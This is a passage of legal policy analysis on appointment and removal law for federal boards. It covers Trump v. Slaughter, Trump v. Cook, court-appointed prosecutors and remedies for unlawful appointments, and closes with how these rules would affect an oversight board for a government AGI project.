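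The Office then reasoned that a department head had appointed the Reserve Bank presidents. The governors collectively lead a department, and since 1868 the Supreme Court has allowed a subordinate to select an inferior officer if the department head approves. The governors can reject candidates until the directors propose one they approve, and they can dismiss those directors. The regional directors decide which presidents vote each year, but a president needs no new appointment to vote because setting monetary policy is germane to the president's existing job.

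The Office classed the Reserve Bank presidents as inferior officers because the governors may dismiss them at will. The statute requires the governors to state the "cause" of a dismissal in writing. Greene had taken "cause" to mean misconduct, but the Office thought any reason would do. A Reserve Bank's own directors may also dismiss its president, but the Office would require the governors' approval, because a body that cannot appoint an officer should not be able to remove one.

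This explanation is better than Greene's, but it depends heavily on the power of dismissal, because nobody in the executive branch can overturn the committee's decisions about buying and selling securities. *Braidwood* did not settle whether power to dismiss, without power to review, is enough to make someone an inferior officer. If Greene was right that the governors need evidence of misconduct to dismiss the presidents, then no supervisor can dismiss them at will or overturn the committee's decisions, and their appointments look invalid under *Arthrex*.

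The theory also fits awkwardly with the committee's purpose. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court kept a Federal Reserve governor in office while she challenged her dismissal. The decision's official summary lists the regional banks' role among the features that distance the Federal Reserve from ordinary politics. Yet under the Justice Department's view, the governors could fire a bank president over a single vote.

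Scholars disagree about whether the structure is lawful, but some who doubt it do not expect judges to change it. *The Federal Reserve and the Constitution* (2024) predicts that even the current Supreme Court would leave the committee alone, but concedes that some of the Court's statements about appointments suggest otherwise. An essay in Law & Liberty calls the committee unconstitutional under recent doctrine but considers the defect "essentially cosmetic" and welcomes the obstacles to suing. On the legal blog Notice & Comment, Daniel Hemel disputes another scholar's claim that the Reserve Banks are "almost certainly unconstitutional".

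Those obstacles would not protect a board that gave orders. A borrower cannot prove that different committee members would have lowered interest rates, but a company ordered to close a factory can easily show an injury.

Under the Justice Department's theory, Congress could copy the Federal Reserve's method even for a board with coercive power. Regional or private groups could propose members, as long as a Senate-confirmed commission approved each one and kept control over them. But the commission would need real freedom to refuse proposed members. The Office warned that a list from a group outside the commission's control would raise different questions. In 2017, the Justice Department objected on similar grounds to a bill that would have made the President choose the head of the US Copyright Office from a panel's list.

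### When a corporation counts as government

Congress sometimes sets up a corporation to do public work and declares that it is not part of the government. The *Lebron* case showed that such a declaration can have little effect. Michael Lebron, an artist, wanted to put a political advertisement on a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. Amtrak, which controlled the space, refused, and he sued under the First Amendment, which restrains only the government.

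Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government agency. The Supreme Court accepted that this declaration could settle which ordinary statutes applied to Amtrak, but not whether Amtrak had to respect the Constitution. It held that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes because Congress had created it by a special law to pursue public goals and the President appointed most of its directors. In 2015 the justices took the same approach in the freight railways' lawsuit over train standards, and decided that Amtrak was not, in "practical reality", an independent private business.

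The accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund* is an even clearer example. Congress organised it as a private nonprofit corporation and declared that it was not a federal agency. But both sides agreed that it was part of the government under *Lebron*, and the Court applied the Appointments Clause to it.

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute is a nonprofit corporation with much less power. Congress created it in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 to fund studies that compare medical treatments, and again declared that it was not a government agency. The Comptroller General appoints nearly all of its governors, who include patients, doctors, insurers and drug makers. The others are the heads of two federal health research agencies, or their delegates.

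The institute would probably count as government under *Lebron*, because Congress created it by special law and a federal official, the Comptroller General, chooses most of its governors. If so, their appointments are lawful only if they are not officers, because the Comptroller General is an agent of Congress under *Bowsher* and is very unlikely to qualify as a department head under *Buckley*.

The best defence of the governors' appointment is therefore that their powers are limited. They fund research and publish the results, but they cannot make any insurer pay for a treatment. Members of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which also assesses medical evidence, are officers because insurers must cover the services it recommends. If Congress gave the institute's findings the same effect, the Comptroller General could no longer appoint its governors.

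The institute's control over money is still a possible weakness. It awards research contracts from a federal trust fund, and *Buckley* held that only officers could decide which presidential candidates qualified for public money. The institute could reply that candidates who met the conditions had a legal right to the money, while researchers have no right to a contract. That distinction is reasonable, but a court might care more about who controls the spending.

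Congress could try to avoid *Lebron* by leaving a corporation entirely in private hands. The Justice Department has taken different positions on whether the Appointments Clause would then apply. In 1996 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Clause does not cover private bodies. In 2007 it took the view that people who permanently exercise power under a federal statute can be officers even if they work outside the government.

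A truly private body would face another obstacle even if the 1996 view is right, because courts do not let private parties exercise what they call core governmental power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not let some mining companies regulate others. Private contractors may still do some government work, and the Fourth Circuit noted in the airports case that this includes running prisons that hold people under federal orders. A federal agency could also adopt a private group's safety standards as binding rules, as long as the agency's own officers made the decision.

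## Presidential removal after Trump v. Slaughter

Whoever appoints a board member has influence only while that member stays in office. Suppose a nine-member board has six members the President would never have chosen. If he can dismiss members at will, he can fire those six on his first day in office and keep the other three.

The President might not need to remove a member to influence her, because she may vote differently if she knows that one vote could get her removed. The Supreme Court said in 1935 that an official who serves "only during the pleasure of another" could not be expected to be independent.

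Dismissing a member only empties the seat, which must still be filled lawfully. A divided board's value therefore depends on whether the President needs a reason to dismiss members, and on what the board can do while seats are empty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President usually needs no reason to dismiss them.

### The two trade commissioners

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces laws against unfair competition and consumer deception. It has five seats with seven-year terms, and no more than three commissioners may belong to one party. Under the statute, the President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

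When President Trump began his second term in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. The chair, a Democrat, resigned, as outgoing chairs usually do. In March the President fired the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse either of misconduct.

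Slaughter and Bedoya both sued, though Bedoya later resigned and dropped out of the case. The trial court ruled for Slaughter because a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, had upheld the same statutory provision. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3.

### Why the President may dismiss

Chief Justice John Roberts built his majority opinion on the first sentence of Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in a President. The argument runs roughly as follows:

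1. The Constitution gives the whole of the executive power to one person.
2. That person cannot do all the work, so officers use some of the power on his behalf.
3. If they could use it against his wishes, he would no longer control it, and voters could not fairly hold him responsible for the results.
4. He must therefore be able to dismiss them at will.

Roberts supported the first step by citing the framers' experience of state government. Almost every state in the 1780s had a weak governor who could act only with a council's consent. The framers chose a single President instead, and Hamilton defended the choice by arguing that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility."

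For the last step, Roberts relied on a debate in the First Congress that produced what lawyers call the Decision of 1789. The House was creating a Department of Foreign Affairs and had to consider who could dismiss its head. Some members thought the Senate must agree, and others thought Congress could settle the matter however it liked. Madison argued that the power already belonged to the President. The House deleted a clause that made the secretary "removable by the President," because it might suggest that Congress was granting the power, and substituted one that assumed he had it.

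In *Myers*, the 1926 postmaster case, the Supreme Court turned that history into doctrine. Chief Justice Taft wrote that the President must be able to remove those "for whom he can not continue to be responsible."

The Court decided *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, nine years after *Myers*. William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner whom President Hoover had appointed, had called his own agency "an instrument of oppression." President Roosevelt fired him two years into Humphrey's term. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It distinguished *Myers* by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial," and therefore not part of the executive power.

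Roberts showed that the Court no longer held the view of executive power behind *Humphrey's Executor*. The Court had treated lawsuits to enforce the law as the President's responsibility in *Buckley* and described agency regulation as executive in *Chadha*. In *Morrison* it conceded that even the FTC of 1935 had powers it would now call executive. In his view, all that remained of *Humphrey's* was the rule that members of an agency with no executive power may be protected from removal. He added, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

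Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old rule for ninety years in designing agencies. Roberts replied that this reliance was the problem, because an agency shielded from the President tends to become more dependent on Congress rather than free of politics. He quoted a 2001 article that made the same point by Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters in the case.

### Which boards the ruling reaches

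The Supreme Court identified three executive powers that the FTC exercises. The agency writes rules with the force of law, including rules that define unfair business practices. It decides cases against companies in its own hearings and can order them to comply before the dispute reaches a court. It also sues in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025.

Many agencies have at least one of these powers. The dissenters listed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies that the ruling would probably change. The example board would mainly command a government project rather than private companies, but that hardly helps protect its members from removal, because control of the government's own operations is close to the core of what Taft called the President's "general administrative control."

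The majority did not define the outer limits of executive power or decide whether Congress may protect judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. Citing *Buckley*, it also said that Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own functions. A body that only investigates and reports therefore has the best chance of keeping members whom the President cannot dismiss at will. Those members would have no power to stop anything, but they could finish an inquiry even if it embarrassed the President.

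Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress gave these agencies broad powers partly because it thought the President would not control them. The President now controls them and can veto any bill that would take the powers back. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto, although a simple majority was enough to grant the powers.

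The Court's usual remedy makes this worse, because when it finds a limit on dismissal invalid, it normally strikes out that limit and leaves the agency's powers in place. Congress could try to prevent that outcome with a clause in the new statute under which the board's powers lapse if a court removes its members' protection. Roberts left open what the Court would do if someone argued that Congress would have preferred no agency to one under presidential control. An express clause would be much better evidence of that preference than a judge's guess about what Congress would have wanted.

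### The Chief Justice on a board

Slaughter's historical examples included the Sinking Fund Commission and the Mint's board of inspectors. The Chief Justice sat on both ex officio, and the President could not dismiss him, so these early boards looked partly independent of the President.

Roberts, citing the scholars Aditya Bamzai and Saikrishna Prakash, answered that the President could have ended the Chief Justice's service on the board while leaving him on the bench. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that there was no evidence that any President had done so. Even if one had, he could not have appointed a second Chief Justice, so the seat would have stayed empty. Roberts saw no constitutional difficulty in an empty seat, because the President would be responsible for whoever remained.

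On Roberts's reading for the majority, Congress cannot protect a board seat by giving it to someone with a secure job elsewhere, such as a federal judge. The President can still remove that person from the board, though they keep their other job. Neither side could point to an actual dismissal, so the historical evidence is limited.

Near the end of the opinion, Roberts wrote that the Senate may refuse to confirm the people a President wants, but that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work." As a statement about dismissal, this is hard to reconcile with any executive officer staying in place against the President's wishes because judges chose her. Reading it as a ban on appointments by judges would be a stretch, because the case did not involve such appointments and the Appointments Clause expressly allows them for inferior officers.

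### Justice Sotomayor's dissent

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, began by noting that the only removal the Constitution mentions is impeachment, a power it gives to Congress. Congress also creates the offices and may pass the laws necessary to run them. The British Crown could not freely dismiss its officers when Parliament had limited its power to do so. She thought it would be odd if people who had just rebelled against a king had silently given their President more power than the king had.

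She also thought the majority had misread the Decision of 1789. The House was debating whether the Senate had to take part in dismissals, and decided that it did not. No version of the bill barred Congress from requiring the President to have a reason for a dismissal. Prakash, a scholar Roberts relied on, had written in 2006 that the decision had not barred such a requirement.

Roberts replied that if the Constitution gives the President a power, Congress can no more limit it than it can limit the power to pardon. That is a good answer if the removal power is exclusive, but whether it is exclusive was the question, and a vote about the Senate's role can hardly settle that.

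Later practice also supports Sotomayor's position. In 1887 Congress gave members of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, protection from removal, and it later did the same for dozens of other bodies. More than a dozen Presidents accepted such laws with little objection. In her view, they were balancing accountability to the President against other constitutional values, such as stability and impartial administration, and elected officials were better placed than judges to strike that balance.

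Her most useful point for board designers is that a President who can fire members can also defeat the other safeguards. He can get around a party limit by firing everyone from the other party, and he can end a long term early whenever he likes. The FTC had two of its five commissioners left when the Supreme Court ruled. She warned that a President could fire enough members to reduce a commission to its chair.

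The dissent's argument about 1789 is stronger than the majority's, but the majority is right that the FTC plainly executes the law. That was enough to decide the case once six justices had accepted that the President must be able to remove at will anyone who executes the law.

### What Trump v. Cook held

On the same day, five justices let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her job. In August 2025 a housing official had accused her on social media of claiming two homes as her principal residence to get better loan terms. The President posted that she must resign, and five days after the accusation he announced that he was removing her for cause. No President had tried to fire a governor before in the central bank's 111-year history.

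A trial judge ordered that Cook stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, so the justices had to consider whether the government was likely to win ultimately. They thought it was not, mainly because of how the President had dismissed her. Cook had a fixed term, and the statute let him remove her only "for cause." Shortly before Congress chose those words, the Court had explained that an officer with such a term must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. A post linking to a news article did not meet that standard.

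The majority also held that judges may review the President's reasons. Whether a cause is sufficient depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job, and the cause must not be an excuse for finding a "more congenial" replacement. The justices did not decide whether the accusation against Cook was true or serious enough, and the President may try again to remove her if he follows the proper procedure.

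Summaries of *Trump v. Cook* differ over whether the Court also decided if Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal without cause is constitutional. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, called the decision a narrow ruling about Cook's chance to argue her case, and Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) gives the same ground for the decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that the protection is constitutional.

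Each account is right about part of the opinion. The government had not disputed that Congress could protect the governors, but Justice Thomas did in his dissent, and the majority answered him at some length. In a footnote, the majority described itself as "upholding the constitutionality of the Federal Reserve as currently structured." Because the procedural ground was enough to decide the application, a later Court could treat this passage as not binding. That seems unlikely, because five justices joined it deliberately, over Justice Amy Coney Barrett's objection that they should not discuss the issue.

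The majority relied on history in its treatment of the Federal Reserve, which it regarded as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States. Those banks had been largely free of presidential control. DLA Piper (2026) reported that the majority had placed the Federal Reserve among bodies that do not exercise executive power, but the opinion contains no such finding and expressly accepts the Federal Reserve's "existing enforcement authorities."

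Defenders of a new board could argue that it qualifies for the same exception because the majority did not demand an exact historical match. The majority asked whether the Federal Reserve was consistent with the principle behind the early banks, that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy. Defenders could state that principle more broadly, as a rule that some powers are too tempting to leave with whoever holds office, and apply it to advanced AI. Sotomayor asked in *Slaughter* why the principle should be limited to monetary policy.

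The Supreme Court left very little room for this argument. It tied the exception to central banking and declined to suggest that even the Federal Reserve could keep its protection from removal for new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy." A new board with no counterpart in the 1790s would have a much weaker claim to the exception, and Congress probably could not protect its members from removal by placing the board inside the Federal Reserve.

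### What is left of Morrison

*Morrison* also upheld the independent counsel's protection from dismissal, because the justices thought the President still had enough control to do his constitutional job.

Roberts cited *Morrison* against *Humphrey's Executor* but did not overrule *Morrison*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that earlier decisions had confined the *Morrison* exception to inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. Members of a board that writes rules would not qualify, though a prosecutor with one case might.

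Even the exception for inferior officers may not last. Roberts quoted Madison's phrase about a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers to the President, and the government's lawyer did not deny at the hearing that the same logic applies to inferior officers. The best defence of the exception is that the President can now dismiss an inferior officer's superior at will. In *Free Enterprise Fund* the Court objected to two layers of protection, one for the officer and one for the superior, and *Slaughter* has removed the superior's protection in most agencies.

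For selection by judges, the more important question is whether the President can dismiss court-appointed officers. Under the old rule from *Hennen*, whoever appoints an officer may also dismiss that officer unless a statute provides otherwise. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* may allow the President to dismiss court-appointed inferior officers directly. The administration was already dismissing such officers in 2026.

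### The prosecutors whom judges chose

The President nominates the US attorney for each federal district, and the Senate confirms the nominee. When the post is vacant, the Attorney General may fill it for 120 days. After that, section 546(d) of title 28 of the US Code lets the district's judges appoint someone to serve until the vacancy is filled.

In February 2026, judges in northern New York appointed Donald Kinsella as U.S. attorney, and the White House fired him within hours. James Hundley, chosen by judges in eastern Virginia, lost his post just as quickly. In July, the judges in western Washington unanimously picked Roger Rogoff, a former state judge and federal prosecutor. ABA Journal's *He was sworn in as U.S. attorney before 8 a.m* reports that he took the oath at 7:40 a.m. and was dismissed by email within the hour.

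Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote that judges can appoint a temporary US attorney "and POTUS can fire them," according to Fortune's *Trump fires Seattle US attorney Rogoff* (2026). He also complained that the judges had not consulted the administration before appointing Rogoff.

Rogoff sued, and Fortune's *Fired after being sworn in, former Seattle U.S. attorney sues Trump administration* (2026) described him as probably the first of the dismissed court appointees to do so. According to JURIST's *Former federal prosecutor in Seattle sues Trump for unlawful firing* (2026), his complaint relies on section 546. He argues that he may serve until the Senate confirms someone, and that the President cannot rewrite the law to require presidential approval of the judges' choice.

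According to PBS's *This is about the rule of law*, the Justice Department maintains that the President can remove any court-appointed interim US attorney. The department's best statutory support is section 541(c), which makes "each United States attorney" subject to removal by the President. Rogoff can answer that section 541 deals mainly with US attorneys appointed by the President, and that under *Hennen* only the judges who appointed him may remove him.

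The government has the stronger case on dismissal. "Each" is a broad word, and *Hennen*'s rule applies only when no statute provides otherwise. A right to serve "until the vacancy is filled" also doesn't clearly protect anyone from removal. In *Cook* the Supreme Court explained that an end date without some protection from removal only sets the maximum time an officer may serve, citing an 1897 case about a federal district attorney. If the statutes were unclear, *Slaughter* would give a court more reason to side with the President, since the majority placed the decision to sue at the core of executive power.

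Rogoff's argument about what happens after a removal is more persuasive. The president's power to fire a member appointed by judges does not include the power to appoint a replacement, so the judges could keep naming new people. Michael Dorf had expected something like this division between removal and appointment.

The administration soon asked the judge in the case to step aside, and Law & Crime reported that he categorically refused. Judge Wright had warned in the 1960s that letting judges choose officials would cause this kind of trouble, because those officials would end up in their courts.

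Repeated appointments by the judges might not achieve much anyway, because the office kept running without their appointee. The administration had installed Charles Neil Floyd as interim US attorney in October 2025. When his 120 days ran out, the judges declined to appoint him. Bloomberg Law's *Seattle Bar Readies to Confront Trump on Next US Attorney Firing* reports that he then took the title of "first assistant" and continued to run the office. The President could therefore leave the judges' post empty, because Floyd was already doing the work.

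### Voting rules that survive at-will removal

A board that needs several votes to act is harder to run in this way. Congress can set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present, or require a supermajority for important decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests both as possible responses to *Slaughter*. It notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, and that some boards, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, already have quorums set by statute.

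These rules do not protect anybody's job. They change what the President gains by firing people. Suppose he dismisses five members of a nine-member board and keeps four allies. Whether the four can act depends on how Congress worded the rule:

| What the statute requires for a decision | Can the four remaining members act? |
|---|---|
| A majority of those voting, with no quorum | Yes, with three votes |
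| A majority of those voting, with five members present | No, they need another member |
| Two-thirds of the members in office | Yes, with three votes |
| Seven votes in favour | No, they need three more members |

The third rule fails because each dismissal lowers the number of votes needed. Congress should therefore require a fixed number of votes. The President would then have to fill the empty seats before the board could approve anything, and if the seats require confirmation, he would have to bargain with the Senate. That gives senators leverage when the other party controls the Senate. When his own party controls it, he can refill the board with allies and reach seven votes, unless a valid party limit prevents him.

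Congress also has to decide what happens when the board has too few members to act. If a licence needs seven votes, a board with fewer than seven members cannot grant one, so dismissing members could delay an activity the President wants to proceed. If the activity may continue until seven members vote to stop it, he can prevent a shutdown by dismissing enough members. A high threshold for approvals is therefore a good safeguard against haste, but a high threshold for shutdown orders makes it easier for a President to disable the board.

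Even the first arrangement has a drawback. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. Rules that prevent a board from approving a dangerous experiment may also prevent it from approving an urgent repair.

A President who wanted the board to work without its missing members could try to appoint acting ones. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act, the general law on acting officials, does not let him place acting members in Senate-confirmed seats on boards that govern independent agencies. But a board inside a department might fall outside that exclusion, and Congress could weaken the exclusion by writing a looser rule into the board's own statute. The remaining members might also delegate the board's powers to the chair or the staff while they still had a quorum, so that nobody would need to fill the empty seats. To prevent this,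 Congress would have to provide that acting members do not count towards the required votes, and that the board may not delegate decisions that need those votes.

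## What happens to the decisions of an unlawfully appointed board

If Congress lets the wrong people choose a board's members, the board will probably start work anyway, because federal courts do not check appointments in advance. It may write rules and refuse licences for years before anyone challenges it. A judge who then finds the appointments invalid must decide what to do about the board's past decisions, and courts have treated such decisions in several ways.

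### Who may sue

Federal courts hear only real disputes, so a challenger needs standing. According to Harvard Law Review's *Axon Enterprise, Inc. v. FTC* (2023), a commentary on a case about the timing of such suits, the challenger must have suffered an injury that the challenged conduct caused and that a ruling is likely to remedy.

A company that a board has fined or ordered to stop work can usually show all of this. People the board does not regulate have more trouble, as did the investors who challenged the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee.

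It also matters whether the challenger objects to how officials were appointed or to how hard they are to dismiss. When a company objects to protections against dismissal, some lower courts rely on *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) to require something close to proof that the official would not have acted against it if the President had been free to fire that official. A company can rarely prove this. Gamboa (2025), in *Illegitimacy Here and Now*, argues that these courts have read *Collins* too broadly and made some unlawful protections almost impossible to challenge.

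Most of this difficulty does not arise when the appointment was invalid, because a board member who was not lawfully appointed had no authority to act against the company, whatever the President wanted.

### When a suit may begin

Until 2023, a company facing an agency's in-house proceeding often had to finish it before a court would consider whether the agency was lawful. The Supreme Court changed this in *Axon Enterprise, Inc. v. FTC*.

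Axon, which makes police equipment, bought a competitor in 2018. The FTC investigated for more than eighteen months and then told Axon to undo the purchase or face an enforcement action. Axon sued in a federal trial court instead, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional. Two courts told Axon to raise the argument before the FTC and appeal if it lost. An accountant, Michelle Cochran, brought a similar suit against the SEC, and a different appeals court let her continue.

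The justices ruled for both challengers on April 14, 2023, by a vote that SCOTUSblog's *Axon Enterprise, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* records as 9–0. Justice Kagan's majority opinion considered three questions:

1. **Would a later appeal give the challenger meaningful review?** It would not, because the injury was having to go through "an illegitimate proceeding, led by an illegitimate decisionmaker." An appeals court can cancel a fine, but it cannot undo a proceeding that has already happened.
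2. **Was the claim separate from the enforcement case?** It was, because the agency's constitutionality had nothing to do with whether Axon or Cochran had broken the law.
3. **Did the agency have useful expertise?** It did not, since the FTC knows about competition and the SEC about securities, but neither specialises in the separation of powers.

The decision settled where challengers could make their arguments without ruling on the arguments themselves. Neither challenger's main complaint was about an appointment, but Kagan's reasoning applies at least as well to a claim that a whole board is unlawfully appointed. A judge can now hear such a claim before the board has decided anything about the challenger, but does not have to pause the board's proceeding in the meantime.

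Waiting to challenge an appointment is risky. The Supreme Court sometimes allows a late objection, as it did in *Freytag*, but it called that one of the "rare cases" in which it would use its discretion to do so. HCAMag's *Care One loses constitutional fight to halt decade-long NLRB proceedings* describes a late objection that failed. A judge at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, held 39 days of hearings between 2012 and 2014. The employers first raised their constitutional objections in 2023, when the stalled case was about to resume. Courts in two states refused to halt it, and the Board's judge ruled against the employers in 2024.

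### What a court can order

In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court gave the Federal Election Commission's past acts "de facto validity", meaning that they counted as valid although the commissioners had not held office lawfully. According to Justia, the Court took this idea from cases about badly drawn electoral districts, where courts leave standing the laws passed by legislators elected under an unconstitutional map. The Court relied on the same cases when it gave Congress 30 days to repair the Commission. Chief Justice Warren Burger declined to join the part of the opinion that validated the past acts.

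This approach prevents chaos, but it gives no relief to a person who has already lost before an invalidly appointed official. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a person's case in *Ryder v. United States* (1995), which concerned the civilians on the Coast Guard court. A court martial had convicted Ryder of drug offences, and a three-judge panel that included two of those civilians upheld the conviction. Ryder challenged their appointments while his case was still before the Coast Guard court. A higher military court agreed that the appointments were invalid but let his conviction stand, treating the judges' acts as valid de facto.

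The justices unanimously reversed. According to the Federalist Society's summary, someone who makes a timely challenge to the appointment of the officer judging his case is entitled to a decision on the merits of that challenge. Ryder got a new hearing before properly appointed judges. The justices also declined to extend *Buckley*'s leniency beyond its facts. Few people would challenge an appointment if their punishment stood even when they won the challenge.

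In *Lucia*, the Supreme Court also required the new hearing to be before a different official. The SEC's original judge had already heard the evidence and ruled against Lucia, so giving that judge a valid appointment afterwards would not have been enough. Gamboa notes that the commissioners could also hear the case themselves.

Unlawful appointments can leave a board with too few valid members to make decisions. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court held that President Obama had unlawfully appointed three members of the five-seat labour board during a short break in the Senate's business. That left only two valid members, too few for a quorum. According to a comment quoted by Greabe (2020), every decision in which the three had taken part was invalid, though the ruling did not threaten earlier Presidents' appointments. If courts found that six members of a nine-member board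 held their seats unlawfully, the other three would probably also be too few for a quorum.

Courts sometimes strike the unlawful words from a statute and leave the rest in force, which lawyers call severance. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the justices struck the limit on dismissing the accounting board's members. They let the board's past acts stand because the SEC had validly appointed the members, so the accounting firm still faced the same members after winning its constitutional argument.

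Severance is less useful when the appointment itself is invalid. If a statute says that the Speaker shall appoint three members and a court deletes that sentence, the statute no longer says who fills the seats. A court might apply the Constitution's default of presidential nomination and Senate consent, but in *Buckley* the justices left Congress to fix the statute. Congress can name a second appointer in advance in case a court rejects the first, as it did for the Northwest power council.

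An agency can also try ratification, in which a lawfully appointed official reviews an earlier decision and adopts it. After the D.C. Circuit objected to the Federal Election Commission's two non-voting members in 1993, the remaining commissioners voted again to pursue some pending cases. In *FEC v. Legi-Tech* (1996), the same court accepted the new vote, even though the commissioners might only have been confirming their earlier decisions.

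But ratification can come too late. In the dispute over the National Rifle Association's payment, the Solicitor General approved the Commission's request for Supreme Court review only after the filing deadline had passed, and the justices held that the late approval did not count.

The choice of remedy can matter as much as the ruling on the appointments. Suppose a board refuses a company's licence, and a court later agrees with the company that the board's structure is unlawful:

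| Remedy | Example | What happens to the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Validate past acts and give Congress time | *Buckley* | It stands |
| Order a new hearing | *Ryder*, *Lucia* | It falls, and lawful members decide again |
| Cut out the unlawful provision | *Free Enterprise Fund* | It stands if the members' appointments were valid |
| Accept ratification | *Legi-Tech* | It stands once lawful members adopt it |

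A company that objected early would have a strong claim to a new hearing before properly appointed members. But those members could refuse the licence again for the same reasons.

### The Comey and James indictments

Sometimes a new hearing is impossible because the government's deadline has passed, as may have happened in the prosecution of former FBI director James Comey.

In September 2025 the Attorney General made Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide, interim US attorney for eastern Virginia. Halligan soon obtained indictments of Comey, for allegedly lying to Congress, and of Letitia James, New York's attorney general, for alleged mortgage fraud. Both argued that Halligan's appointment was unlawful because an earlier interim appointee had already used up the 120 days allowed for the Attorney General's interim appointments, so only the district's judges could make the next one.

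Because those judges had a stake in the outcome, Cameron Currie, a judge from South Carolina, heard the challenge. Currie agreed with Comey and James in November 2025 and dismissed both indictments. The Attorney General had tried to ratify Halligan's work, but Currie rejected this. She reasoned that the government's theory would let it send anyone off the street to seek an indictment and approve the indictment later.

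The dismissals left the government free in principle to bring the charges again. But the legal deadline for charging Comey had passed a few days after his indictment, and Currie suggested that an invalid indictment had not extended it. Prosecutors still had time to charge James again, but two grand juries refused to indict her that December.

The government appealed, and the Fourth Circuit heard the case on September 15, 2026 (Goudsward 2026, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases against Trump*). Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* reported that two of the three judges seemed to agree that the improper appointment doomed the cases. No ruling had been reported by early December.

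In a related case that has moved faster, another federal appeals court held on August 21, 2026, that John Sarcone was serving unlawfully as the top federal prosecutor in northern New York when he subpoenaed Letitia James's office (CBS News, *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*, 2026). Hausmann (2026) reported in *Acting U.S. attorney was serving illegally when he subpoenaed Letitia James* that his 2025 investigations of her therefore could not go ahead.

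The Justice Department has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sauer, Duva and colleagues ask whether someone who becomes an office's "first assistant" after a vacancy arises may serve as its acting head, and whether someone who is not the acting head may still receive nearly all of the office's duties by delegation. If the Court answers yes to either question, a President will find it easier to keep an office running without a leader confirmed by the Senate or chosen by judges.

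### The clause that disabled the airports authority

Congress can decide some of the consequences of an unlawful appointment in the statute that creates the board. When it created the Board of Review for Washington's airports in 1986, it provided that if a court stopped the Board from working, the airports authority would lose the power to do anything the Board was entitled to review, such as adopting a budget or changing its master plan.

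The airports would have stayed open. Without a new budget, the authority could still pay its debts, cover routine operating costs and finish spending that it had already approved. But it could not easily expand the airports, which was the main reason for creating it.

The clause gave the authority a reason to defend the Board. The authority's directors would have had more freedom without a body that could veto their decisions, but they stood to lose their most important powers if the courts struck the Board down. The authority therefore defended the Board all the way to the Supreme Court. Congress risked much less, because the authority would have to ask Congress for those powers back, and Congress could set new terms. The clause helps explain how congressional leaders kept so much influence in the 1991 redesign.

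Congress meant the clause to deter challenges to the Board, but it also made them easier to bring. The residents who sued wanted to stop a new terminal and the noise they expected. Without the clause, striking down the Board would not have helped them, because the directors could have gone ahead with the terminal on their own. Under the clause, a ruling against the Board would also block the master plan. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this when it found that the residents had standing.

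A similar clause could suspend a government AGI project's powers if a court struck down its oversight board. The President would then have a reason to defend the board. But opponents of the project would have a reason to challenge the board's appointments, even if they had no objection to its members. A President who thought the project urgent could also press Congress to revive it quickly with weaker oversight. If the clause instead ended only the board's powers, a President who disliked oversight would benefit if the board lost in court.

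### Why timing matters for AI oversight

Suppose a board refuses permission to deploy an AI system, and eight months later a court rules that its members held their seats unlawfully. Lawful members can reconsider the application. The developer has lost time and perhaps a great deal of money, but the system can still be deployed.

If the board had approved the system, the same ruling might achieve little, because invalidating the approval would not reverse its effects. By then the system might have designed weapons, found flaws in other countries' computer networks or helped to build its successor. If someone had copied the model outside the project, a court order would not bring the copies back.

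Standing rules make this worse, because a company that receives a refusal can sue, but people who fear an approval may struggle to show an injury that sets them apart from everyone else. The airport residents could point to homes under particular flight paths. It is harder to sue over a risk that the whole population shares, so judges are more likely to hear claims that a board was too cautious than claims that it was too hasty.

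A shutdown order raises a different problem because it needs to take effect quickly. A contractor running the system could ask a judge to suspend the order while the court considered the board's appointments, and the system might keep running in the meantime. If the government ran the whole project itself, its managers might not need a court, because the President could tell them to ignore the board on the ground that its members were not lawful officers.

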